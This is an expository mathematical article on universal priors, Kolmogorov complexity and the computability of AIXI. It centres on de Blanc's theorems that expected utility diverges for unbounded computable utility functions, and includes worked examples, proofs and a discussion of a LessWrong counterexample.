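# Divergence and computability of expected utility over programs under universal priors

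## Programs, universal priors and expected utility

Expected utility is the standard way to score an option whose outcome is uncertain. It is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. This sum always exists when there are finitely many outcomes, but it may not when an agent considers every hypothesis a computer program could describe, because the sum then has infinitely many terms. A universal prior gives every computable hypothesis some positive weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in 1964 as a general theory of prediction. Marcus Hutter later built on it to define AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected discounted reward under a universal prior over environments.

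We can ask whether the sum exists and whether any algorithm can compute or approximate it. De Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that the sum fails to converge for every unbounded computable utility. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied a case where the sum exists because rewards are bounded, and measured how far it is from being computable. Both results use a few ideas from computability theory.

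### Programs and halting

A program is a finite string of symbols, so the programs of a language can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Program i computes a function φᵢ from natural numbers to natural numbers. The usual mathematical model of a computer is the Turing machine, which has finitely many internal states and an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine takes a number i and an input x and runs program i on x. The run either halts with an output or continues forever without one. A program computes a total function if it halts on every input, and a partial function if it halts on only some.

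No algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the run halts. If one could, some program would compute the function g with g(i) = φᵢ(i) + 1 whenever program i halts on input i, and g(i) = 0 otherwise. That program has a number k on the list and halts on every input, so g(k) = φₖ(k) + 1 = g(k) + 1, which is impossible.

Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that much the same argument shows that no algorithm can list exactly the total computable functions. From such a list f₀, f₁, f₂, … one could compute fᵢ(i) + 1 for each i, and this new total function would differ from every entry. The argument fails for a list of partial functions because φᵢ(i) may be undefined, in which case φᵢ(i) + 1 is undefined too and the new function need not differ from φᵢ. So an agent whose hypotheses are the total functions has no general method for separating the programs that compute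 them from those that hang. De Blanc therefore requires only a computable function that gives, for each program describing a hypothesis, a positive lower bound on that hypothesis's probability. The function may return anything for other programs.

### Self-delimiting programs

A natural weighting gives a program of length n the weight 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. If every binary string counts as a program, this is not a valid prior, because the 2^n strings of each length n have a total weight of 1 and the sum over all lengths is infinite.

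The remedy is to require self-delimiting programs, where no program is the beginning of another. A machine can then tell where its program ends without an end marker. To make any string self-delimiting, write as many ones as it has bits, then a zero, then the string itself: 101 becomes 1110101. This turns n bits into 2n + 1. Applying the trick to the length alone, and then appending the string, brings the cost down to about n + 2 log n + 1 bits, as *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) works out. (Logarithms here are to base 2.)

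The weights 2^(−|p|) of self-delimiting programs p, where |p| is the length of p in bits, sum to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). To see why, suppose a machine reads its program from a stream of fair coin flips. The stream begins with p with probability 2^(−|p|). Two different programs cannot both begin the same stream, because the shorter would then be a prefix of the longer, and no self-delimiting program is a prefix of another. These events are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1.

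### Kolmogorov complexity and the priors m and M

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine U. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, while the record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million. Changing U changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, since one universal machine can simulate another using a fixed translation program. Gács (2021) gives this theorem in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, along with the bound K(x) ≤ n + 2 log n + c for a string of n bits, and observes that most strings have no description much shorter than themselves.

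The universal prior on outputs, m(x), is the probability that U halts with output x when its program comes from coin flips:

m(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p with U(p) = x.

The shortest program for x contributes 2^(−K(x)) to m(x), so m(x) is at least that large. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, credit Leonid Levin with the coding theorem, which gives the matching upper bound that m(x) is at most a constant times 2^(−K(x)). The proof in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) uses the converse of Kraft's inequality. Because the values m(x) sum to at most 1, each x can be given a self-delimiting codeword of about −log m(x) bits. A fixed decoder turns codewords back into strings, so K(x) exceeds −log m(x) by at most a constant. The total weight of all programs for x is therefore at most a constant times the weight of the shortest.

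Solomonoff's prior M is better suited to predicting a growing sequence. It uses a machine that writes its output one symbol at a time, never erases, and need not halt. M(x) is the probability that the output starts with x. Leike (2016) explains in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that M is also a weighted average of hypotheses, which are all the probability assignments ν that an algorithm can approximate from below. Each ν is weighted in proportion to 2^(−K(ν)), so every hypothesis in the class has positive prior weight.

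Neither m nor M is quite a probability distribution. The values of m sum to Chaitin's halting probability, Ω, which is less than 1 because some of the coin-flip weight falls on programs that never halt and so belongs to no output. With M, the shortfall appears at every string x. Over a binary alphabet, M(x0) + M(x1) is strictly less than M(x) because, as Hutter (2005) points out in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, some programs print x and then stop, or run forever without printing more.

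Such an assignment is called a semimeasure. On single outputs, a semimeasure assigns non-negative values that sum to at most 1. On sequences, it can assign a string's continuations less total probability than the string itself, and the difference is the semimeasure loss at that string.

### Expected utility as a series

In de Blanc's setting the agent picks an input k, an unknown function h returns h(k), and the agent values that output. With p(f) for the probability of hypothesis f and U now for the utility function, the expected utility of k is

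the sum of p(f) · U(f(k)) over all hypotheses f.

A toy machine with only four programs shows the arithmetic. The input is fixed, and each program's weight serves as its probability.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output | Utility | Weight × utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1/4 | none: never halts | none | no term |
| 110 | 3 | 1/8 | 3 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 111 | 3 | 1/8 | 7 | −8 | −1 |

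The sum is 1/4. Two programs print 3, so on this machine m(3) = 5/8 and K(3) = 1, while m(7) = 1/8 and K(7) = 3. The outputs have a total weight of 3/4, and the remaining 1/4 is the weight of program 10.

The quarter of the weight on programs that don't halt can make the ranking of actions change when we shift the utilities. Suppose a second action makes all four programs halt with an output of utility 0.2. Its expected utility is 0.2, which is less than the first action's 0.25. If we add 1 to the utility of every output, the first action gains only 0.75 and reaches 1, while the second gains a full 1 and reaches 1.2. Under an ordinary probability distribution, this shift could not change any ranking. Leike and Hutter likewise state that, in their setting, rescaling and shifting the rewards leaves the best policies unchanged if the environment is a true probability measure. Dividing by the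 total weight of the halting programs would fix the toy case, giving 1/3 for the first action, but it would ignore the possibility that a program produces no output.

In practice, someone who has run program 10 for a billion steps without result generally cannot rule out that it will halt later. If all utilities lie between −8 and 8, a later halt can change the sum by at most 2, but if utilities are unbounded, there is no limit on the possible change.

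With infinitely many hypotheses the sum becomes a series. It converges if the running totals settle on a number, coming within any margin of it and staying there. Take hypotheses numbered n = 1, 2, 3, … with weights 2^(−n):

- If hypothesis n has utility n, the terms are 1/2, 2/4, 3/8 and so on, and the series converges to 2.
- If it has utility 2^n, every term equals 1 and the series diverges to +∞.
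- If it has utility (−2)^n, the terms are −1, +1, −1, +1 and so on. The positive terms alone add up to +∞, the negative terms alone to −∞, and the expected utility is undefined.

In a subtler case, the terms are 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. In this order they sum to about 0.693, but if each positive term is followed by two negative ones, they sum to half as much. Any numbering of programs is a convention, so no order of the hypotheses is privileged. This expected utility is therefore undefined too, because its positive and negative parts both diverge. Expected utility is finite only if the series converges even when every term is replaced by its absolute value.

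If no utility exceeds b in absolute value, the absolute values of the terms in the expected utility sum add up to at most b, so the sum converges absolutely. The sum can also converge when utility is unbounded, if the prior shrinks fast enough to offset the growth in utility. A universal prior does not guarantee this, because short programs can have enormous outputs. A program of a few dozen bits can output a tower of a hundred exponents, and de Blanc's theorem uses programs of this kind.

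### What the utility is defined on

The literature assigns utility to three different kinds of object. In de Blanc's 2007 paper, the object is a single output, a natural number. The 2009 sequel, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers an agent that acts and perceives forever, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. No halting computation can read such a sequence to the end, so utility counts as computable here if an algorithm can produce lower and upper bounds on it from each finite beginning of the sequence, and these bounds converge to the true value as the beginning grows.

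Suppose the perceptions are bits and the t-th bit adds 2^(−t) to the utility if it is a 1. After n bits, the rest can add at most 2^(−n), so this utility is computable. A utility that is 1 if a 1 ever appears and 0 otherwise is not computable, because both values remain possible after any number of zeros. De Blanc calls the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions perhaps the most philosophically questionable one in the paper. It resembles supposing that a person cares about their perception of family and friends but not about the family and friends themselves.

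Leike and Hutter use the narrowest kind of utility function, a discounted sum of rewards. At each step t, the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1, which is multiplied by a discount factor γₜ. The discount factors have a finite sum, which bounds the utility, so expected utility always converges. AIXI's value function is the expected discounted sum of future rewards, divided by the sum of the remaining discount factors. The open issue for this value function is its computability.

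### Degrees of computability

A real-valued function f is computable if an algorithm, given x and a margin of error, halts and outputs a number within that margin of f(x). For example, the function 2^(−|x|), the probability that |x| fair coin flips produce x, is computable.

The prior m is only lower semicomputable, meaning that an algorithm can approximate it from below with estimates that never decrease. The algorithm runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds 2^(−|p|) to the estimate for x whenever a program p halts with output x. Every estimate is a lower bound, but there is no general way to compute how far it is below m(x). Kolmogorov complexity is upper semicomputable, because a similar algorithm can approximate it from above. It starts with the length of a program that contains x and prints it, then lowers the estimate whenever it finds a shorter program that prints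 x.

Limit computability is a still weaker property, under which the estimates converge to the true value but may rise and fall on the way. Prediction with M is the standard example. The probability that y follows x is M(xy)/M(x). Estimates of the numerator and the denominator both increase, so the ratio can move either way, and Leike shows that it is not lower semicomputable. Hutter points out that limit computability does not provide even the one-sided bounds that semicomputability does. Leike compares the method to an anytime algorithm, which someone can interrupt at any time to get a provisional answer. The answer will be close to correct if the algorithm ran long enough, but there is no way to know whether it did.

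The arithmetical hierarchy extends this ranking upwards. It classifies a yes-or-no question by the quantifiers, "there is" and "for all", that must stand in front of a condition an algorithm can check:

- Σ₁ questions need one "there is". Program n halts if there is a number t such that it halts within t steps.
- Π₁ questions need one "for all". Program n never halts if, for all t, it is still running after t steps.
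- Σ₂ questions have the form "there is … such that for all …", and Π₂ questions the form "for all … there is …". Whether a program computes a total function is a Π₂ question: for all inputs there is a number of steps within which it halts.

Higher levels add more alternating quantifiers. A question is Δₙ if it has both a Σₙ and a Πₙ form, and the Δ₁ questions are exactly those an algorithm can decide.

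Leike and Hutter place a function f on this scale by asking whether f(x) > q for a rational number q. For m this is Σ₁, since it holds if the estimate passes q at some stage. Upper semicomputable functions are Π₁ and limit computable functions are Δ₂, the highest level that an ordinary Turing machine can approximate. An algorithm that can approximate f(x) to any precision may still never settle whether f(x) > q if f(x) = q.

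Repairing M also makes it less computable. Solomonoff's normalisation rescales the probabilities of the next symbol so that they add up to 1, and the result is limit computable but no longer lower semicomputable. A more thorough repair discards every program that ever stops printing. To confirm that x keeps more than a given weight q after this, one must check that for every length n there is a stage at which the continuations of x by n symbols have accumulated more than q. This is a Π₂ condition, and Leike proves that for some universal machines the resulting prior is not even limit computable.

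## Why expected utility diverges when outputs have unbounded value

A universal prior gives long programs very little weight, but short programs can produce large outputs. If utility can grow without limit, some short programs have outputs whose utility far outweighs their improbability. The proof for the prior m on single outputs takes only a few lines.

Let U be a computable utility function that is never negative and has no upper bound, and suppose for simplicity that its values are rational numbers. For k = 1, 2, 3, …, let n_k be the first number n with U(n) ≥ k³. A program can find n_k from k by computing U(0), U(1), U(2) and so on until it reaches a value of at least k³. The search always ends because U is unbounded. Adding this search to a program for k gives a program for n_k, and the search has a fixed length, so K(n_k) ≤ K(k) + c for some constant c. Gács gives the bound K(k) ≤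 2 log k + c′ for whole numbers. It follows that m(n_k) ≥ 2^(−K(n_k)) ≥ C/k² for some constant C > 0, and the term for n_k in the expected utility satisfies

m(n_k) · U(n_k) ≥ (C/k²) · k³ = C · k.

These terms grow without limit, so the expected utility is infinite.

If U also takes negative values, the argument applies separately to its positive and negative parts. A computable utility that is unbounded only above has expected utility +∞ under m, and one unbounded only below has expected utility −∞. If it is unbounded in both directions, both parts diverge and the expected utility is undefined.

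Expected utility diverges even if U grows slowly. The function log log(n + 2) only reaches 10 when n has 309 digits, but for this U, n_k is 2^(2^(k³)) − 2, which a short program can compute from k. Taking logarithms is the classical solution to the St Petersburg game, which pays 2^k dollars with probability 2^(−k) and so has infinite expected winnings. If utility is the logarithm of the winnings, the game's expected utility is finite. This solution fails under m, because log(1 + U) is unbounded and computable whenever U is.

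The same conclusion follows from Gács's proof that for every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν there is a constant c > 0 with m(x) ≥ c · ν(x) for all x. The prize distribution of the St Petersburg game is one such ν. For a utility that grows more slowly, a more extreme computable game, which pays n_k with probability proportional to 1/k², has infinite expected utility. Since m(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the game's probability for every prize x, the expected utility under m is infinite too.

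### Short programs with large outputs

Suppose a 20-bit program prints 2^65536, and U(n) = n. The program's weight is 2^(−20), so it contributes 2^65516 to the expected utility. A 1000-bit program with the same output would still contribute 2^64536.

Existing languages come close to this. Binary lambda calculus is a minimal programming language whose programs are self-delimiting strings of bits. BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* lists the programs with the largest known outputs at each length. With U(n) = n, some of them contribute the following amounts:

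| Program length in bits | Output | Weight × utility |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 2^16 = 65,536 | 2^(−18) |
| 35 | 3^27, about 7.6 × 10^12 | about 222 |
| 36 | 2^256 | 2^220 |
| 38 | 2^65536 | 2^65498 |
| 49 | more than Graham's number | more than Graham's number divided by 2^49 |

Four extra bits raise the contribution from about four millionths to a number with 19,717 digits. Graham's number is far too large to write out even as a tower of exponents.

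Tromp (2026) notes in *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* that binary lambda calculus does not quite give the shortest descriptions up to a constant, as Kolmogorov complexity requires. A variant whose programs can also contain raw data meets this requirement, and it needs at most two more bits than binary lambda calculus for the same output. This lowers the contribution of 2^65536 in the table to 2^65496.

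### De Blanc's theorem

The prior m covers single outputs. De Blanc proved divergence for an agent that chooses inputs and learns from the results, with a prior that need not come from any particular machine. The agent has already tested the environment, the unknown function h, on a finite set I of inputs, so it knows h(i) for each i in I. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The hypotheses include every total computable function that agrees with the data on I. De Blanc calls this set S_I. The agent may consider other functions as well, even uncomputable ones.
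- The prior p has a computable floor p̄. This is a computable function that returns a rational number for every n, with 0 < p̄(n) ≤ p(φₙ) whenever φₙ is in S_I. The prior itself may be uncomputable.
- There is an unbounded computable function Ū, with rational values, such that |Ū(n)| ≤ |U(n)| for every n. The utility U itself may be uncomputable.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every untested input diverges.

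Universal priors that weight functions by the length of their programs satisfy the second assumption. It takes at most about 2 log n bits to specify the number n, so the function φₙ has a weight of at least C/(n + 1)² for some constant C > 0, which is a computable lower bound. This bound still holds for the remaining functions after the agent makes an observation. The agent discards the functions that contradict the observation and divides the remaining weights by their sum, which is at most 1, so no remaining weight gets smaller.

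Collecting any finite amount of data therefore doesn't remove the divergence. An agent that has discarded every contradicted hypothesis knows what a tested input k will return, so the expected utility of that input is U(h(k)), but the expected utility of every untested input still diverges.

### A function that outgrows every computable function

Fix an untested input k. De Blanc defines B(x) as the largest output that any of the programs 0, 1, …, x gives on input k, ignoring the programs that don't halt on k. (If none of them halts, let B(x) = 0.)

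B is related to the Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. In one common version, BB(n) is the most steps that an n-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that a mostly amateur team established the fifth only in 2024. Tromp's lower bound for the sixth is a tower of 2s whose height is a tower of 2s whose height is a tower of ten 2s.

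The proof needs the lemma that, for every total computable function f, B(x) > f(x) for infinitely many x. The lemma follows from Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem, which lets a program use its own number. More precisely, for any computable function Q(i, x) there is a program e such that φₑ(x) = Q(e, x) for every x.

To construct e, let s(u) be the number of the program that, on input x, runs program u on the pair (u, x). Let v be a program that computes Q(s(u), x) from the pair (u, x), and let e = s(v). On input x, program e runs program v on (v, x), which gives Q(s(v), x) = Q(e, x).

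Suppose the lemma is false for some f, so that B(x) > f(x) for only finitely many x. Then B never exceeds f by more than some fixed amount d. Let F(x) = f(x) + d + 1, so that F(x) > B(x) for every x. F is computable because some program computes it, even though we may have no way to find d. By the recursion theorem, there is a program e that outputs F(e) on every input. Since e is one of the programs 0, 1, …, e, and it outputs F(e) on input k, B(e) is at least F(e). This contradicts F(e) > B(e).

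BusyBeaverWiki gives a related argument for binary lambda calculus that needs no self-reference. Suppose an r-bit program could compute, for every length, the largest output size among programs of that length. Then a program of 5n + r + 26 bits could output a number whose size is at least the maximum for length n². Once n² exceeds 5n + r + 26, this output is larger than any program of that length can produce, which is a contradiction. A variation shows that the maximum eventually overtakes every computable function and stays ahead. De Blanc's proof only needs B to exceed each computable function infinitely often.

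### From large numbers to likely enough hypotheses

The programs that attain B output large numbers, but those numbers may have little utility and the programs may contradict the agent's data. De Blanc solves both problems with a map G that turns any program n into another program, G(n). On input x, program G(n) works as follows:

1. If x is in I, it returns the observed value h(x), which it looks up in a finite table.
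2. Otherwise it runs program n on k. If this halts with an output v, it returns the first number y with |Ū(y)| ≥ v.

G is computable because it only has to write program G(n), not run it. If program n halts on k, the search in step 2 must end because Ū is unbounded, so G(n) halts on every input. G(n) then computes a total function that agrees with the data, so this function is in S_I. For example, if program 17 outputs 10^100 on input k, then G(17) describes an environment that matches all the agent's observations but returns an output with utility of at least 10^100 in absolute value on every new input.

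To bound how improbable these hypotheses can be, de Blanc defines q(x) as the largest value of 1/p̄(G(y)) over all y ≤ x, rounded up to a whole number.

The paper's claim that G(n) computes a function in S_I for every n is false if program n never halts on k, because G(n) then runs forever on every untested input and its function isn't total. The floor p̄ only has to be positive for functions in S_I, so p̄(G(n)) may be 0, which would make 1/p̄(G(n)) undefined. We can repair the definition by taking the maximum only over those y ≤ x for which p̄(G(y)) is positive, and letting q(x) = 1 if there are none. An algorithm can check whether a rational number is positive, so q is a total computable function. The omitted programs don't matter, because the rest of the proof only uses programs that halt on k.

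For each j large enough that at least one of the programs 0, 1, …, j halts on k, let u be one whose output on k is B(j), and let f be the function that G(u) computes. By the lemma, B(j) > q(j) for infinitely many j. For each of these,

|U(f(k))| ≥ |Ū(f(k))| ≥ B(j) > q(j) ≥ 1/p̄(G(u)) ≥ 1/p(f).

Multiplying the first and last quantities by p(f) gives p(f) · |U(f(k))| > 1. So f contributes a term of absolute value greater than 1 to the expected utility of k.

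The same f could arise from several values of j, but only finitely many, because |U(f(k))| is fixed while B(j) grows without limit. Infinitely many different terms are therefore greater than 1 in absolute value. The terms of a convergent series must tend to 0, so this series diverges in any order of summation. Applying the lemma to j · q(j) instead of q(j) also shows that the terms are unbounded.

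If U is never negative, every untested input has an expected utility of +∞, so expected utility can't rank these inputs. Discounting the future makes no difference, because this setting has a single output and no later rewards.

### Goetz's proposed counterexample

Phil Goetz tried to refute the theorem in *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, a post from 2011 on the forum LessWrong. The hypotheses are f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, with

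fᵢ(k) = (2(1 − 1/2^k))^i,

and fᵢ has probability 3/4^i. These probabilities sum to 1. The utility function is U(n) = n, which is unbounded. Since fᵢ(k) is never more than 2^i, the expected utility of any input is at most the sum of 3 · 2^i/4^i over all i, which is 3. (The outputs aren't all whole numbers, but rounding them down would fix that.)

The arithmetic is correct, but the hypotheses don't meet de Blanc's conditions. The agent's data fully determine S_I, which is the set of all total computable functions that agree with the data. One commenter described a function that is missing from Goetz's list. It equals f₄ on every tested input and −k on every other input k. It agrees with the data if f₄ does, so if f₄ is in S_I, this function must be too. (De Blanc's outputs are natural numbers, but k would work as well as −k.) Goetz accepted the objection and added a note to the post saying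 that the counterexample doesn't work.

Another commenter proved that no computable list could have been complete. The proof uses the diagonal argument that rules out a computable list of all total computable functions, but applies it only to untested inputs so that the new function still agrees with the data.

Goetz then objected that S_I might be uncountable. The theorem would then apply to nothing, because no prior can give positive probability to each of uncountably many hypotheses. But S_I is countable, because it contains only computable functions and there are only countably many programs to compute them.

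In the discussion, Goetz pointed out a way to avoid the theorem. Expected utility could converge if the agent were allowed to give zero probability to hypotheses whose only support is that no evidence has ruled them out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold at all times except on one particular day. A commenter agreed that this would make the counterexample work. However, such a prior is no longer universal. If one of the excluded hypotheses is true, the agent can never come to believe it, because updating on evidence leaves a probability of zero at zero.

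### What the computable floor contributes

Another comment on Goetz's post argued that de Blanc's result is easy to oversell because it depends on a strange constraint. The floor must return a number for every program n, even though there may be no way to tell whether program n describes a hypothesis.

This is indeed the assumption that makes the proof work, and we can see why by using the recursion theorem more directly. Choose any number t > 0, and write a program g that uses its own number. On tested inputs, g returns the observed values. On any other input, it computes p̄(g). If p̄(g) is positive, it returns the first y with |Ū(y)| ≥ t/p̄(g), and otherwise it returns 0. In both cases g halts on every input and agrees with the data, so it computes a function in S_I. It follows that p̄(g) is in fact positive. The absolute value of this function's term in the expected utility of any untested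 input is therefore at least

p̄(g) · t/p̄(g) = t.

Since t can be as large as we like, the terms are unbounded and the series diverges.

This argument replaces B, G and q with a program that computes a lower bound on the probability of its own hypothesis, then returns an output valuable enough to outweigh that bound. The argument would fail if computing p̄(g) could take forever, because g might then not halt and its function might not be in S_I.

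A prior close to one that a commenter suggested shows that the theorem fails if the procedure for computing a lower bound on the prior may run forever on some programs. Take a prior based on program length, divide the weight of each hypothesis f by 1 + |U(f(k))|, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1. Each term in the expected utility of k is now at most a constant times the original weight of f, so the series converges. If U is computable, we can compute a lower bound on the new probability of φₙ by running program n on k and working out the utility of its output. The bound is positive for every total function, but the procedure runs forever if program n doesn't halt on k. By de Blanc's theorem, no procedure that halts for every n can compute a lower bound on this prior that is positive for every total function.

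The comment is right about where the result comes from, but the constraint is less strange for a universal prior than it sounds. We can know a program's length without running it, so a prior based on length always has a computable lower bound. Under the modified prior, by contrast, the agent has to consider a hypothesis less likely because of how much is at stake if it is true.

### Bounded and unbounded utilities

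De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. A bounded utility always gives a convergent sum, as we have seen. If U is computable and unbounded, de Blanc's theorem applies once we have a suitable Ū. When U has rational values, we can take Ū = U. When its values are real numbers, an algorithm can estimate |U(n)| to within 1, and we can take Ū(n) to be that estimate minus 1, or 0 if the result is negative.

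The theorem does not cover some uncomputable utilities. For example, if U(n) = K(n), where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the utility is unbounded, but every computable lower bound on it is bounded. Suppose an unbounded computable function Ū satisfied Ū(n) ≤ K(n) for every n. The first n with Ū(n) ≥ t would have a complexity of at least t. But a program could find that n from t, so the complexity of n would be at most about 2 log t, which is impossible when t is large. Gács proves the corresponding result for programs that need not be self-delimiting, and compares the argument to Berry's paradox about "the least number that cannot be defined in less than 100 words".

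The theorem doesn't cover this utility, but its expected value under m is still infinite. Consider a lottery that picks a length ℓ with probability proportional to 1/ℓ² and then outputs ℓ random bits. Most strings of ℓ bits have a complexity of at least ℓ − 1, so the expected complexity of the output is at least a constant times the sum of (ℓ − 1)/ℓ² over all ℓ, which is infinite. The lottery is computable, so for every string x, m(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the lottery's probability of outputting x. The expected complexity under m is therefore infinite too. Some other uncomputable utilities are unbounded but grow slowly enough for their expected values under m to converge.

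## The divergence result for infinite histories of perceptions

The 2007 theorem covers an agent that values a single output. In the 2009 sequel, de Blanc proves a similar result for an agent that acts and perceives forever, as AIXI does, and values the whole sequence of its perceptions. To prove it, he has to find finite strings of perceptions that guarantee high utility whatever comes after them.

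### Environments and policies

In each cycle n, the agent chooses an action yₙ from a set Y and then receives a perception xₙ from a set X. Both sets consist of natural numbers and may be infinite. The unknown environment h now maps each finite string of actions to a perception, so that xₙ = h(y₁…yₙ). A policy maps the actions and perceptions so far to the next action.

Suppose the actions are 0 and 1, and h returns 5 if the agent has chosen 1 an even number of times and 9 otherwise. Under the policy of always choosing 1, the perceptions are 9, 5, 9, 5 and so on. Any policy and environment together determine the entire sequence of perceptions, so the agent is uncertain only about which environment it is in.

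The utility function U assigns a real number to every infinite sequence of perceptions. To find the expected utility of a policy after some history, the agent works out the complete sequence of perceptions the policy would produce in each environment that agrees with the history, then averages the utilities of these sequences, weighted by its updated probabilities for the environments.

The prior p must meet the same conditions as before, including a computable floor p̄. De Blanc's example gives program i the weight 2^(−i), counting from i = 1, discards the programs that don't compute total functions, and divides the remaining weights by their sum. No algorithm can carry out the discarding step, but 2^(−i) is still a valid floor. The agent may also consider uncomputable environments, even uncountably many.

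### Computable and computably unbounded utilities

A prefix is a finite beginning of a sequence. For a computable utility U, let U_L(s) and U_U(s) be the lower and upper bounds that an algorithm can compute from a prefix s. Both converge to the utility as the prefix grows. The bounds are rational numbers or ±∞, so an algorithm can return −∞ and +∞ until the prefix is long enough for finite bounds. For example, if the perceptions are natural numbers and U(x) = x₁, the best bounds are 0 and +∞ before the first perception, and both equal x₁ from then on.

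The theorem needs only part of this. Let D be the set of all infinite sequences that begin with the agent's history so far. De Blanc calls U *computably unbounded from above* on D if there is a partial computable function U_L, from prefixes of sequences in D to whole numbers, with two properties:

- If U_L(s) exists, every sequence in D that begins with s has a utility of at least U_L(s).
- For every whole number m, there is a prefix s with U_L(s) > m.

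This condition is weaker because it requires no upper bounds, the lower bounds need not converge to the utility, and the algorithm may run forever on some prefixes. Any computable utility that is unbounded above on D satisfies it, because we can round the lower bounds down to whole numbers and let the algorithm run forever whenever the bound is −∞.

Some uncomputable utilities satisfy it too. Let U(x) be x₁, plus 1 if a 7 appears after the first perception. Until a 7 appears, no algorithm can narrow the utility to a range smaller than 1, because one may still come. But x₁ is still a lower bound on the utility, and it can be as large as we like.

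### The search procedure H

The proof needs a computable function H that takes a number m and returns a string s with U_L(s) ≥ m. If U_L were total, H could compute U_L for one string after another until it found a value of at least m. Since U_L may be partial, this search could get stuck on a string for which the computation never halts.

H avoids this by limiting the time it spends on each attempt. It goes through all pairs (t, i) of natural numbers, and for each pair it runs U_L on the i-th string for up to t steps. If the computation finishes and the value is at least m, H returns that string. Some string has a value of at least m, and computing that value takes finitely many steps, so the search eventually reaches a successful pair.

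The order of the pairs matters. In the first version of the paper, from July 2009, de Blanc tried every i for t = 1 before t = 2. There are infinitely many strings, so that search would never have reached t = 2. The revised version uses Cantor's pairing function, which gives the pair (a, b) the number (a + b)(a + b + 1)/2 + b. The search then runs through (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) and so on, and reaches every pair after finitely many others.

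H returns a finite string, but an environment must supply perceptions forever. De Blanc extends the string by repeating a fixed perception c. This can't bring the utility below m, because the lower bound holds for every continuation in D.

The argument has a small gap, because the search could return a string shorter than the agent's history, and the repeated c might then contradict what the agent has already seen. Searching only among strings that begin with the whole history fixes this. These strings must have arbitrarily high values of U_L, because only finitely many prefixes are shorter than the history.

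### From H to divergence

We can now adapt the map G of the earlier proof. For any program n, let G(n) be a program for an environment that does the following when it receives a string of ℓ actions:

1. It runs program n on input 0. If this halts, call the output v.
2. It computes H(v) and returns the ℓ-th perception in that string, or c if the string has fewer than ℓ perceptions.

If program n halts on 0, this environment agrees with the agent's history, and its perceptions have a utility of at least v.

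The rest is the Busy Beaver argument from the 2007 proof, with the same repair for programs that never halt. It shows that infinitely many of these environments f have perceptions with utility above 1/p(f), so each adds more than 1 to the expected utility.

The perceptions in these environments depend only on how many actions the agent has taken, not on which ones. The same infinite collection of large terms therefore appears in the expected utility of every policy, including a policy of doing nothing.

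Large positive terms rule out a finite expected utility, but it may be either infinite or undefined, since the negative terms may diverge too. De Blanc states three results. The examples in the table are for an agent that has not yet perceived anything and whose perceptions can be any natural number.

| U on D | Expected utility of every policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computably unbounded from above | Undefined or +∞ | U(x) = x₁ gives +∞ |
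| Computably unbounded from below | Undefined or −∞ | U(x) = −x₁ gives −∞ |
| Computably unbounded both ways | Undefined | U(x) = x₁ if x₁ is even, −x₁ if it is odd |

The second result follows from the first applied to −U. The third follows from the other two, because an expected utility can't be both +∞ and −∞. In the first case, if the agent considers only computable environments and U is bounded below on D, the expected utility is +∞.

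### Conditioning on a longer history

As in the 2007 setting, these environments agree with the agent's history, so updating on it never makes them less likely, even if the history is long and orderly.

There are always such environments, because a program can contain the whole history as data. The draft essay *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)* gives an example for an agent whose utility is proportional to the number of happy lives in the universe. For each m, one hypothesis is a program that outputs every observation the agent has made and then simulates a happy life f(m) times, where f is an extremely fast-growing computable function. Storing the observations takes C bits, where C may be huge but doesn't depend on m. Specifying m takes about log m more bits, so the hypothesis has a weight of about 2^(−C)/m. The sum of f(m)/m over all m diverges, and multiplying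 it by the constant 2^(−C) doesn't change that, so the expected utility diverges too.

If the history is predictable, a much shorter program can run the true environment for n cycles and then switch to something else. Specifying n takes at most about 2 log n bits, so the weight of this hypothesis falls no faster than a constant divided by n². Under a universal prior, after a million cycles of perfectly regular perceptions, the weight of an abrupt change at the next cycle is still at least about 10^(−12) times the weight of one at the start.

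A history can determine the utility. With U(x) = x₁, every policy has an expected utility of +∞ before the first cycle. Once the agent has perceived x₁ = 5, every sequence in D has utility 5, so every policy has an expected utility of 5. The theorem no longer applies, because U is bounded on D.

The same thing eventually happens with any computable utility. Along every sequence the two bounds converge to the same real number, so after finitely many cycles they differ by less than 1. From then on, no future can change the utility by as much as 1, and expected utility is finite. There may be no limit, fixed in advance, on how many cycles this takes. For example, the utility might be the perception that arrives after a delay given by the first perception. If x₁ = 1000, then U(x) = x₁₀₀₁, and expected utility diverges for the next thousand cycles, whatever the agent learns about its environment.

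### Finite alphabets

These examples allow infinitely many perceptions. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025), like most work on AIXI, assumes a finite alphabet of perceptions. A camera with a fixed number of pixels and colours can also produce only finitely many images. With a finite alphabet, every computable utility function is bounded, so de Blanc's theorem does not apply to any of them.

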